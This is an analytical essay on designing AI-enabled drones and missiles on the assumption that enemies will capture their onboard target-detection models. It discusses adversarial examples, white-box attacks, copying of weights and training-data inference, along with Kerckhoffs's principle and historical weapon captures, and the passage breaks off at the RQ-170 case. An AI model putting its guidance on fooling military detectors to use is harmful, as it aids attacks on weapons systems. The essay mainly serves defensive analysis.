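# Designing AI-enabled weapons on the assumption that their models will be captured

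## What an AI-enabled weapon carries and what its capture gives away

AI-enabled weapons are drones, missiles and other munitions that use trained software models to find, recognise or follow their targets. In many of them the model runs on an onboard computer, so the weapon needs no radio link to an operator or server at the moment of attack. These weapons carry their software with them, and many come down, whole or in pieces, where the enemy can collect them. Designers can treat each such loss as an accident to prevent, or they can plan from the start for an enemy who has read everything on board, as cryptographers have long done with cipher machines under Kerckhoffs's principle. How much designers must do under the second approach depends on what the weapon holds and what an enemy can do with it.

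### The onboard model

An onboard model is a trained neural network that runs on the weapon itself rather than on a distant server. Target recognition is the usual example. The drone's camera supplies a picture as a grid of numbers, and the network puts these numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. For each object it finds, it returns a box around the object and a score for each type it can recognise, such as truck, tank or artillery piece. Other software then steers the drone to keep the chosen box in the middle of the picture.

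A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by as it processes an input. *SoK*, an early survey of machine learning security (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), describes a model as a function h that takes an input x and a set of weights θ. The architecture (the number of layers and how they are connected) determines the form of h, and the weights determine the rest of its behaviour, so anyone who has both can run the model.

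An algorithm sets the weights during training. Engineers feed the network labelled pictures, and the algorithm compares each prediction with the label and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, many thousands of times over. The engineers then measure accuracy on pictures left out of the training set. After that the weights stay fixed, and the weapon performs only inference, which means computing h for each image from the camera.

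AI models are usually trained in one place and used in another, which affects what a captured weapon gives away. Training needs large computers and many images. A model that recognises enemy drones must be trained on thousands of examples in varied light and weather, from varied angles and through different sensors, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, and people have to label real footage frame by frame. Some collections are far larger. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine, as Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*; that is about 57 years of continuous video. The weapon doesn't have to carry the training data or computers, but it does have to carry the model's weights, which for a compact detector fit in a file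 that anyone with access can copy in seconds.

Inference needs much less. A common choice of hardware is the Jetson, Nvidia's family of small computer modules. Nvidia rates the 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano at 67 trillion operations per second and lists smart drones among the uses of its developer kit in *Develop AI-Powered Robots, Smart Vision Systems, and More*. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes attack drones from a Swedish startup that pick and bomb targets using a small model on this board, without outside communication or human input. The board is an ordinary commercial product. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) reports that Nvidia calls the Jetson Orin a low-cost product for civilian robotics and machine vision, and that Ukrainian experts found such modules in the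 wreckage of Russian drones.

Models also become less accurate when the enemy fields a new vehicle or hangs new netting on an old one. Engineers then retrain the model, starting from the existing weights and using new examples, which generally takes far less data and time than starting afresh. This produces a new set of weights, which a technician loads in place of the old. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that organisations increasingly use models trained by others, either directly or after adapting them to another task in this way.

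Some developers want to do part of the training in the field. The Swedish company Scaleout uses federated learning, in which each site trains on its own recordings and passes on only the changes to the model. Defence Blog, relying on a company statement, reports that this spares armies from moving sensitive footage between sites. It also leaves the footage where the sensors collected it. If that is on the weapon or at a ground station near the front, an enemy who captures it may get the recordings as well as the model's weights.

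### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known experiment cited by NIST, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and made a sign-recognition model misread them, though a driver would still have recognized the signs.

In the notation above, the attacker looks for a change r such that x + r is still a possible input but the model answers differently than it does for x. Researchers usually want r to be small so that a person won't notice it. An army hiding a vehicle from a drone has less reason to keep r small, since there may be nobody looking. It is limited by what paint, nets or panels a crew can fit, and by whether the effect survives mud.

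Accurate models have this weakness because accuracy is an average, which engineers measure on pictures that resemble the training pictures. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model could score 100 per cent on such a test and still fail on many inputs that practically never occur naturally, and an adversary looks for those inputs.

How easily an adversary finds image changes that make the model fail depends on what it knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and design, so it can calculate how changing any part of an image would affect the output and which changes would do the most damage. A black-box attacker has neither, so it must try inputs and observe the outputs, or build an attack on its own model and hope that the attack also works on the real one, which researchers call transfer.

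White-box attacks can be very effective under laboratory conditions. Papernot and colleagues cite one method that fooled an accurate classifier of handwritten digits with 89.4 per cent of its altered images, and another that changed 4 per cent of the pixels on average and produced the wrong answer the attacker chose 97 per cent of the time. These are old results on tiny digital images, and the attackers could set every pixel as they liked. Disguising a vehicle in a field is harder. NIST notes that object detectors are more difficult to fool than image classifiers, because the attack has to succeed for many candidate boxes of different sizes, and that a physical alteration must also survive changes of distance, angle, lighting and camera. The digit results show that the weakness exists and that having the weights helps an attacker find it, but they are a poor guide to how often a painted truck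 would escape detection.

A captured weapon can give its finder white-box knowledge as NIST defines it for adversarial examples, which means knowing the model's architecture and weights. The onboard computer must hold both in some form to work. The same NIST document also has a stricter definition of full white-box knowledge that includes the training data, and it puts an attacker who has the model without the data in an intermediate "gray-box" class. Papernot and colleagues described a civilian version of the problem in 2016, when companies were training models in data centres, compressing them and shipping them on smartphones, where reverse engineering might recover the internals.

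### Countering, copying and disclosure

Capture can do three kinds of harm, and they call for different remedies.

The most obvious use of a captured model is to develop countermeasures, meaning anything that makes the model miss or mistake its targets. The enemy can search the model for weaknesses to exploit. Some of this search is mathematical, but much of it need not be. The enemy can photograph its own vehicles under different nets and paints, run the pictures through the model and keep the disguises it recognises least well. Civilian attackers also seem to prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that had left the detector uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. For an army, the main gain from capture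 may well be the chance to test disguises on photographs before risking vehicles.

Copying means that the enemy uses the model in its own weapons. Hardware is seldom an obstacle when both sides can buy the same boards. The targets are a bigger obstacle, because a network trained to find one army's vehicles is of limited use to that army unless both sides drive similar equipment. Retraining can solve much of this problem. The copied weights already contain what the network learned about edges, shapes, shadows and vehicles seen from above, so the new owner need only supply examples of the targets it wants to find. This saves labelled footage and time. The saving is small for a state whose own models are as good, but could be large for a poorer army or an armed group that gets the file from the captor.

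The third harm is disclosure, in which the enemy infers from the model what its makers trained it on. A detector can recognise a fixed list of things, and the enemy can easily find out which ones it recognises well by running it on pictures of various vehicles. An army that finds its newest air-defence radar on the list has learned that the other side holds pictures of it. Learning more about the training data is harder. NIST distinguishes membership inference (whether a particular picture was in the training set), property inference (what the set was like as a whole) and data reconstruction (what the pictures showed). Such attacks are possible because models can memorise parts of their training data, as Papernot and colleagues report. However, most of the work in their survey dealt with black-box attackers, and the typical concern was a patient's medical record. It is uncertain how much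 an enemy could learn from the weights of a target detector beyond the list of targets. Even a correct inference may mislead, since pictures of a radar can come from a spy or from a parade. Disclosure deserves the most attention where the training pictures come from a source that the enemy could shut down if it knew of it.

An army that loses a weapon can retrain its model and load new weights into the rest of the fleet, and it can do so again after the next loss. Countermeasures that the enemy developed against the old weights may then stop working, though they may still work in part because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Retraining does not affect a copy of the old model on the enemy's computers, which will keep detecting vehicles as well as it did on the day of capture until the vehicles change. Nor does it erase what the enemy has already inferred about the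 training data, although that knowledge does become outdated.

Making a model resistant to manipulation, or quickly replacing one that isn't, protects against countering but not against copying or disclosure. To prevent those, the designer has to either use hardware protection to stop the enemy from reading the computer at all, or keep the most valuable capabilities and the most revealing training data out of the onboard model. An army that fears countering most can accept a steady loss of models if it replaces them fast enough, but an army that fears copying can't, because the enemy needs only one readable model to copy it.

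### Capture, network theft and observation

One way an enemy can learn about a model without capturing a weapon is to break into the developer's network. The break-in yields the same weights and perhaps much more, such as the training pictures, the source code and next year's version, whereas a captured weapon yields only what was loaded onto it. But a well-run network may keep thieves out for years, and NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity, which has established methods for them. Captures are a result of using the weapons. The more drones an army sends across the line, the more of them the enemy collects, however careful headquarters is. The army usually knows when a drone has failed to return, whereas a network thief may leave no trace. However, the army often won't know what state the drone was in when the enemy found it.

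The enemy can also watch the weapon at work, but with much less access to the model than attackers have in the laboratory. According to NIST, attackers who see only a model's answers can often fool it after fewer than 1,000 queries, provided they can submit any picture they like and read the answer each time. Soldiers watching a drone see one outcome per drone, at some risk to themselves, and cannot easily tell whether it missed because of the model, the wind or a damaged camera.

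Capture can give the enemy free access to the model even when the weights stay locked. If the computer still runs and accepts images, the enemy can test it on a bench with as many as it likes. The enemy is still a black-box attacker, but now has the access that laboratory studies of such attacks assume. Measures that only prevent the weights from being read therefore protect better against copying the model than against countering it. What the enemy can extract also depends on damage and encryption. A badly burned board may yield nothing, while one with intact, unencrypted memory is much easier to read. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes an unencrypted Jetson Orin in a Russian drone, though the recovered module in its photograph is charred.

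Capturing one weapon can also endanger other systems. *Trustworthy AI & UAS Technology* (2022), a US Department of Energy briefing on AI in unmanned aircraft, warns that an adversary may capture "edge" devices, which do their computing in the field and include weapons and drones. It adds that stolen models and data may help the adversary craft later attacks, and that compromising one system could lead to the compromise of any other that shares critical assets with it, such as datasets.

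The briefing gives no case or measurement to support its warning, but for onboard models its reasoning is sound and, if anything, understates the problem. Drones trained on the same dataset may still carry different networks, so an attack on one may not transfer to another. But drones from the same production line normally carry the same model file, so an enemy who reads it from one drone has white-box knowledge of every other drone with those weights, including those not yet deployed.

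## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it asks of a weapon

Armies had much the same problem with secret codes long before one captured drone could expose a whole fleet. Every officer who wrote in code needed a copy of the codebook, and an enemy who took one copy could read everybody's messages. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that an army choose a system that stays safe even when the enemy has a complete copy of it, and keep secret only a small key that it can change. Cryptographers still use this approach.

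### The requirements of 1883

Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, distinguished a cipher for a few people who exchange letters for a short while from a method that all the commanders of an army will use indefinitely. Many ingenious tricks will do for a few correspondents. Commanders, however, can't all change their conventions at a moment's notice, and they must never carry any object or paper that would help the enemy read an intercepted message. He therefore set six requirements for a military system:

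1. The enemy must be unable to break it in practice, even if a mathematician could in theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
3. Its users must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

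Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone agreed on his requirements for telegraphy, portability and ease of use, but not on the others. One of the others, that the system could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, now bears his name. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys and designers should consider everything else public knowledge.

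To Kerckhoffs, a system depended on secrecy if the army had to hide its tables, dictionaries or machines. He argued that if too many people hold such a system, the army may lose it in any engagement that one of them takes part in, even if no clerk is a traitor. He considered this reason enough to drop the code dictionary that the French army was using. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's improved grille, a plate with holes for rearranging the letters of a message. He granted that it seemed unbreakable but judged it unfit for war because it required secrecy. His historical survey includes an example of the kind of loss he feared. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

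Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, remark that people often forget the clause about replacing the key. The principle is of little use without it. If the enemy may know the system, something else has to stay secret, and the army will sooner or later lose that too. Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential, but also "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, because it would be wrong to count on it through all the mishaps of a long campaign. The same warning might apply to an army that plans to replace its drones' models every few weeks.

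The requirement to memorise the key is harder for a weapon to meet. An officer could keep the key in his head, so his captured papers did not reveal it. A drone that attacks without a radio link must store everything it needs to recognise a target in its computer's memory, so it has to carry the kind of record that Kerckhoffs forbade commanders to carry.

### Shannon's maxim, open design and obscurity

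Claude Shannon gave the principle a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The paper defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM. The key is the index i, which the users pick with probability pᵢ. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which is now known as Shannon's maxim. Under this assumption, the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, and lacks only the value of i.

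He expected readers to object that real enemies often don't know the system. He answered that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out any system. If the enemy knows only that an army uses one of three types of cipher, he suggested counting the choice of type as part of the key. If the three types are equally likely, that choice adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to a key that in a modern cipher often has 128.

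Shannon points out that a cipher with only one possible transformation provides no secrecy, because the enemy then has the same information as the intended reader. The same reasoning applies to a target detector, although it isn't a cipher. If a thousand drones carry the same model file, anyone who reads the file from one drone knows the model in all of them.

Saltzer and Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers generally in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "open design", reprinted in Shostack's *Friday Star Wars*, is that protection should depend on possession of keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Keys are easier to protect than designs. Separating the two also lets many reviewers examine the design without endangering the system, and lets a sceptical user check that the system is good enough.

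The opposite approach is security through obscurity, which *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines as trying to maintain or increase a system's security by "keeping secret the design or construction of a security mechanism". An army takes this approach with a drone's model if it counts on the enemy not knowing how the model can be fooled. Hiding keys or the date of a raid does not count as obscurity under this definition. Shirey adds that one must assume that widely fielded cryptographic devices will eventually be lost or stolen, and that the adversary will then reverse engineer their algorithms. If that assumption is right for cipher machines, which soldiers try hard to bring back, it is even more justified for weapons that they send into enemy territory to explode.

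*Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point less severely. It argues that everybody relies on secrets, and the mistake is to rely on the wrong kind. Keys make better secrets than algorithms for two reasons. Defenders can easily use different keys in different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks, and if the keys are random, defenders can calculate how much work an enemy would need to guess one. Armies sometimes have no equivalent of a key. A troopship, for example, has to cross the ocean by some route, and its commander can only keep that route secret. The same may be true of some weapons, but designers should first check whether a better secret is available.

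None of this means an army must publish its models. Petitcolas notes that the principle only requires the designer to treat the method as public while creating it. Kerckhoffs went further and wanted a system that military schools could teach openly, but he was writing about ciphers, and the benefits of publication depend on who can use the information. The law professor Peter Swire thinks that "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, in which he weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it improves the defence. According to the summary, he concludes that disclosure in a military setting tends to help only the attackers. An army knows who its own defenders are and can order them to adopt a fix, so it doesn't need to disclose the information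 publicly.

An army can therefore classify a model's weights and still get part of the benefit of open design by giving them to its own testers, with orders to fool the model by any means a captor would have. The testers will be fewer than the public, and perhaps less inventive. But designers should expect an enemy who has the weights, and testing without them does not test the model against that enemy.

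### Looking for the key in a weapon

Machine learning researchers have adopted Kerckhoffs's principle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone who proposes a defence against adversarial examples to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret, which should generally be easily replaceable and non-extractable. Easily replaceable means that the defender can efficiently generate a new secret if the old one leaks. Non-extractable means that an attacker who can query the system cannot learn anything about the secret.

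Their example of an acceptable secret is random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input, because an attacker who knows how the system draws them still doesn't know the next draw. A fixed random vector added to the network's output is a bad secret, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output it expected from the output it sees.

These conditions concern an attacker who sends queries. A captor can also open the computer and read its memory, so a weapon should meet a further condition, that a secret taken from one drone must not unlock the others. There are four obvious candidates for the key.

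The weights are the most natural choice of key, since they are numbers in a file that a technician can replace without touching the hardware, but they make a poor one. A computer can generate a new cipher key in a fraction of a second, whereas new weights require a training run and then tests to check that the model still recognises tanks. Models trained for the same task also tend to share weaknesses, so an enemy with last month's weights can make a decent guess at this month's weak points, while an old random cipher key reveals nothing about its replacement. An enemy can also learn a good deal by querying the model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes how attackers send chosen inputs to a model they can't see and use its answers to build a substitute. The substitute need not have the same weights to be useful for finding adversarial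 examples.

The architecture is even slower to replace, because a new one needs new training and has to run within the speed and memory limits of the onboard computer. It is also easy to guess. If the enemy can narrow the choice to a dozen well-known designs, the secret contains less than four bits of information by Shannon's measure, and the enemy can prepare for all twelve.

Training data stays off the weapon unless the army trains the model in the field. But it is the slowest part to replace, since people have to collect and label new footage. Keeping it secret also does little to hinder the enemy, who can photograph their own vehicles whenever they like and probably have better pictures of them than the drone's makers do. An army may have other reasons to protect its training data, but it can't rely on that secrecy to make the model hard to fool.

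The remaining option is a preprocessing secret, a rule that scrambles or filters each picture before the network receives it, with the details set by a short random number. The number is a proper key because a technician can generate a new one at once, and knowing the old one doesn't help anyone guess it. For replacement to be easy, the network must also work with any such number. If engineers have to retrain it for each one, replacing the key takes about as long as replacing the weights. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019), which takes Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should withstand enemy capture, proposes a related kind of key inside the network.

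How the army distributes a preprocessing secret matters as much as how it works. If the whole fleet shares one number, the enemy will find it next to the weights in the first captured computer it can read. If each drone has its own number, the enemy learns that one and has to guess the rest. If the drone picks a new rule at random for every picture, there is no stored number to steal, but the enemy can still look for a disguise that works under most of the possible rules. This last option comes closest to a key, but experiments would have to show whether it protects a target detector in practice.

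### The case for assuming capture

Applied to weapons, Kerckhoffs's reasoning has four premises: the enemy will capture a copy of the model, the enemy can read that copy, reading it helps them, and security should not depend on a secret that is slow to replace. If all four are true, designers should not let a weapon's success depend on the enemy's ignorance of its model.

How likely capture is depends mainly on numbers. Suppose that one lost drone in 1,000 gives the enemy a readable model. That would be so if, for example, the enemy recovered one lost drone in ten, the computer survived in a tenth of those, and the enemy managed to read a tenth of the survivors. With p for this chance and n for the number of losses, each loss gives nothing away with probability 1 − p, and all n give nothing away with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one readable model is therefore

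1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, the chance passes one half at the 693rd loss and reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 losses and 99 per cent after 5,000. To keep it to 5 per cent over 1,000 losses, an army would have to reduce p to about 1 in 19,500. If the weapon is an expensive missile and the army loses only 20, the chance is 2 per cent even with the original p.

The formula treats the losses as independent. This is reasonable for crashes and fires but not for encryption, which is more likely to fail for the whole fleet or not at all. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding an encryption flaw that lets it read the model in one lost drone in 100, and can read none otherwise. The average is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one readable model after 1,000 losses is now about 10 per cent instead of 63, and further losses barely raise it. So the premise is close to certain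 for cheap, unprotected drones that an army loses by the thousand, but uncertain for a small number of well-protected missiles.

These figures already account for the enemy's ability to read what it captures, which is the premise engineers can do most about. Hardware protection can make a captured model harder to read, but it doesn't stop an insider from leaking the model, which Papernot (2018) names as another way for a black-box model to become a white-box one. The owner also seldom finds out whether the protection worked, and the first sign of failure may be that drones start missing.

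Reading the model may not help the enemy very much. Papernot (2018) argues that black-box attacks are rarely much harder than white-box ones, partly because attackers can use substitute models, and that keeping a design secret therefore brings only limited gains. If this were true of weapons, capture would matter less, but that would not be a good reason to rely on secrecy, which would give little protection even before the first capture. The argument about substitutes also assumes that the attacker can query the model freely, which soldiers under attack by a drone can't do. Secrecy therefore probably protects weapons more than Papernot's argument suggests, and the enemy gains more when it ends, though how much more has to be measured.

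Kerckhoffs rejected the argument that secrecy in war often only needs to delay the enemy, which an officer could still make after accepting all this. Some authorities held that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if its users can change the key. Kerckhoffs found this plausible at first sight, but he objected that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him. He added that once the enemy has solved one message, it can read all later messages in the same key immediately.

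His point about later messages applies in full to drones, though his point about besieged commanders has little bearing on a drone whose attack is over in minutes. The enemy may need weeks to find a good disguise using the first captured model, long after that drone's attack has ended, but the disguise will then work right away against every drone that still carries the same weights.

Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, helps show when the delay is worth having. His example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but if he survives and tells his friends, it won't catch them. On this account, secrecy works as long as each attack is like a first attack, and stops working when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. An armed drone's model is part of the weapon, so its "attackers" are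 the soldiers trying to hide from it. Secrecy works well while they see only explosions, but fails once they can test a working computer from a captured drone and send what they learn to every unit. Swire also advises that anyone at war who knows of a flaw in their own systems should assume the enemy knows of it too.

Swire suggests that defenders can restore the first-attack condition by filling in the old pits and digging new ones at random between attacks. For a drone fleet, this would mean changing the models or fielding several at once. Secrecy is then useful for protecting each model until the next one arrives. If the enemy needs six weeks to exploit a captured model and the army replaces its models every four weeks, secrecy lasts long enough, as long as disguises that work against the old model don't also work against the new one. If the army has no replacement ready, secrecy only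 delays the enemy by six weeks.

### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

Cryptographers can let the enemy have their algorithm because a secret key is enough to protect the message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The number of keys only protects the message if the algorithm has no flaw that lets an attacker skip this search, so Shirey recommends relying on algorithms that experts have reviewed in public for long enough to find and remove the flaws. NIST chose the AES cipher through a long public process of this kind.

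No image classifier offers comparable assurance that an enemy who knows everything except a key cannot fool it. Carlini and colleagues found that researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defences against adversarial examples had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Papernot (2018) likewise sees machine learning as lacking the provable guarantees that cryptography offers.

Kerckhoffs foresaw that people would similarly doubt whether a cipher system could be unbreakable if it didn't depend on secrecy. He conceded that it could not be mathematically unbreakable but insisted that it could be unbreakable in practice. He was right about practice, and Shannon later proved that even perfect secrecy is possible if there are at least as many keys as possible messages. The doubt still applies to target detectors. Their designers can build a model on the assumption that the enemy will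 read it, but they can't promise that it will then be safe.

This limit on the principle makes secrecy somewhat more valuable for weapons than for ciphers. Swire notes that where defenders have already fixed everything they can, revealing a remaining flaw helps attackers without improving the defence. An army would be foolish to give its model's weights away just because it expects to lose them eventually. It can keep them secret, measure how well the model performs against testers who have them, and treat the result as the weapon's expected performance after a capture. If that performance is too low, the army needs a replacement ready, or a way to use the weapon that doesn't depend on the model alone.

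The comparison also fails for copying. Kerckhoffs was happy for neighbouring countries to copy and adopt the French system, because a foreign army with the same cipher and different keys still can't read French messages. A target detector is useful to whoever runs it, and changing the keys in the remaining drones doesn't stop an enemy from using the copy. A detector's list of targets may also reveal what its users know, which a cipher algorithm normally doesn't. Even if a fleet fully met Kerckhoffs's second requirement, so that captured models were useless for building countermeasures, losing a single drone could still give an enemy a useful detector or reveal what the fleet's owner knows.

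## Captured and copied weapons from the Sidewinder to the RQ-170

Armies studied captured weapons long before weapons carried neural networks, and several captures since the 1940s are well documented. These cases give a rough idea of how much an enemy can learn from one specimen, how long it needs to use that knowledge, and how the owner can respond. They can't show how often a lost weapon helps whoever finds it, because people mostly remember the captures that mattered.

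### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The AIM-9 Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. It is the closest of the older weapons to a drone with an onboard model, because it follows its target without help after launch and so must carry everything it needs for that. In 1958 the United States rushed Sidewinders to Taiwan. China's MiG-17s flew higher and faster than Taiwan's F-86s, which often couldn't get within gun range, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. Hollway, in *Falklands 1982*, puts China's losses on 24 September at ten or more MiGs, though he warns that the tally depends on which side is counting.

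One Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 but failed to explode, and the pilot flew home with it stuck in the airframe. The EurAsian Times recounts that Chinese engineers removed the missile, took it apart and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers therefore had a nearly complete missile from the weapon's first battles.

Soviet engineers found that the captured Sidewinder had a homing head much smaller than their own, better steering and stabilisation, and a modular design that made it easy to build and use. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, one of the engineers, called the missile "a university offering a course in missile construction technology", according to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024). The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, two years after the capture.

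Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* says instead that the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so closely that the K-13 had the same part numbers. The two accounts are compatible, since Soviet engineers could have used both the missile and the plans. But if they had the plans, a captor with only one dud missile might have needed more than two years.

The copy soon reached the Americans' opponents. According to Jeffrey Richelson's *Spying on the MiGs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011), American photo analysts studying pictures of MiGs over North Vietnam and China reported in December 1966 that one fighter was carrying two "Atolls", NATO's name for the K-13. By then the Americans had also obtained the Soviet manual for the MiG-21, which gave the best range for firing the missile, and were using it to learn how to survive an attack.

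The Soviets also used what they had learned to defend themselves. Hollway writes that they worked out tactics to defeat heat-seeking missiles while they were copying one. The United States kept improving the Sidewinder, but it would probably have done so anyway, so the later versions are weak evidence of a response to the capture. Because of those improvements, the K-13 was a copy of a missile that the United States was already replacing with better versions.

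### The interned B-29s and the Tu-4

The Soviet Union had already copied a much larger weapon, the B-29. It was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, and its development cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project. CBS News reports that the Soviets asked for the bomber under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies, but the United States refused. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed nearby and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

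Walter Boyne's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes how the Soviet Union copied the B-29. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it exactly within two years. Tupolev's staff dismantled one B-29 completely, kept the second as a reference, flew the third and took parts from the wreck. They measured, weighed, photographed and described every piece, then worked out what it was made of.

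The difficulties were mostly industrial. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses and couldn't convert to American ones, so engineers had to decide for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. They still kept the aircraft within one per cent of its planned weight. They could use a Soviet design for the engine because Soviet factories had been building American Wright engines under licence for years. The hardest part was the system of analog computers that aimed the guns by remote control, which needed components that Soviet industry had never made. Hundreds of factories took part.

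The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order and almost three years after the first landing. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 of them. The Soviets had three flyable aircraft to copy, Stalin's backing and much of a large country's industry. A poorer country with the same aircraft might never have produced a copy.

The Americans knew from the start that they had lost the bombers, but they did not learn until August 1947 that the Soviets had copied them. When three of the bombers appeared at a Moscow air show that month, Western observers hoped they were the interned B-29s. A passenger version also flew past, so the observers had to accept that the Soviets were building their own.

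### The MiG-25 in Japan

The MiG-25, a very fast Soviet interceptor, had worried Western analysts since the 1960s. On 6 September 1976, Lieutenant Viktor Belenko flew one to Hakodate, Japan, and asked for asylum. The aircraft was less than a year old and almost undamaged, and he had brought its training manual. He could also answer questions about it, whereas a captured drone has no pilot aboard to question.

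Japanese specialists began examining the aircraft at once, and an eleven-man American team had its first three days with it from 19 to 21 September. The US Defense Intelligence Agency issued its first technical report on 24 September, 18 days after the landing. The report is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) file. The agency found no surprising advances. The radar used vacuum tubes, and the agency saw no sign that it could pick out an aircraft flying below the interceptor. But the agency had underestimated the interceptor's top speed at sea level, which Belenko gave as 640 knots, against its estimate of 540. It thought the extensive use of steel skin probably explained the difference.

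A former CIA officer whom Richelson quotes called the aircraft "substantially less spectacular" than the intelligence estimates had suggested. According to HistoryNet, it was too heavy to manoeuvre well, had a short range, and its radar could not detect anything below about 500 metres. The Americans had been developing a missile, the Seekbat, specifically to shoot it down, and they dropped the programme that year. They had no reason to copy the aircraft, and the first benefit of capturing it was that they could stop preparing for capabilities it didn't have.

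Japan returned the MiG-25 in pieces after 67 days, which limited what anyone could learn from it. According to an American intelligence note of 30 September, in another Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library *Japan* file (1976), teams were working round the clock but would have to skip some detailed testing and laboratory work. Someone who captures an onboard model has no such deadline, because they can return the drone and keep testing a copy of the file for years.

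The Soviet Union knew exactly what it had lost and when. Its Council of Ministers ordered an urgent upgrade of the MiG-25's weapons, which led to the MiG-25PD, according to testpilot.ru's *MiG-25PD (product 84D) «FoxBat-E»*. The new version had a Saphir-25 radar instead of the Smerch-A and could carry an additional type of missile, according to The National Interest's *Russian Pilot Defected with MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet*.

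Simha (2016), in *How a Soviet pilot's defection to Japan benefitted MiG*, explains that the old radar had to be replaced because American pilots now knew which countermeasures to use against it. He also defends its vacuum tubes, which made it powerful enough to overcome electronic jamming. These points can both be right, because a strong signal gets through jamming even if the enemy knows how strong it is. Secrecy matters more for a weakness such as a blind spot near the ground, which becomes much more dangerous once the enemy has found it. A target detector similarly has some strengths that survive disclosure and some weaknesses that only secrecy protects.

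The CIA also learned about the replacement equipment, from Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute. He first approached the agency in January 1977 and later wrote that he wanted to do what Belenko had done. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history published by the CIA, reports that from 1978 he supplied test results for new Soviet aircraft radars and documents on weapon systems that were not yet fully operational. American military officials estimated that he had saved them up to five years of research and development. The Soviet Union did not arrest him until 1985. By then it had spent years replacing equipment it knew the United States had examined, while the CIA was reading about the next generation. An army that replaces its drones' models after each capture could likewise expose the new models if an enemy has access to the developer's network.

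### The RQ-170 and Iran's flying wings

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed American reconnaissance drone, a tailless flying wing shaped to be hard to detect on radar. On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had shot one down near its eastern border. Four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact aircraft that closely resembled an RQ-170. NATO's command in Kabul said only that operators had lost control of an unarmed American drone over western Afghanistan, according to AIN's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011).

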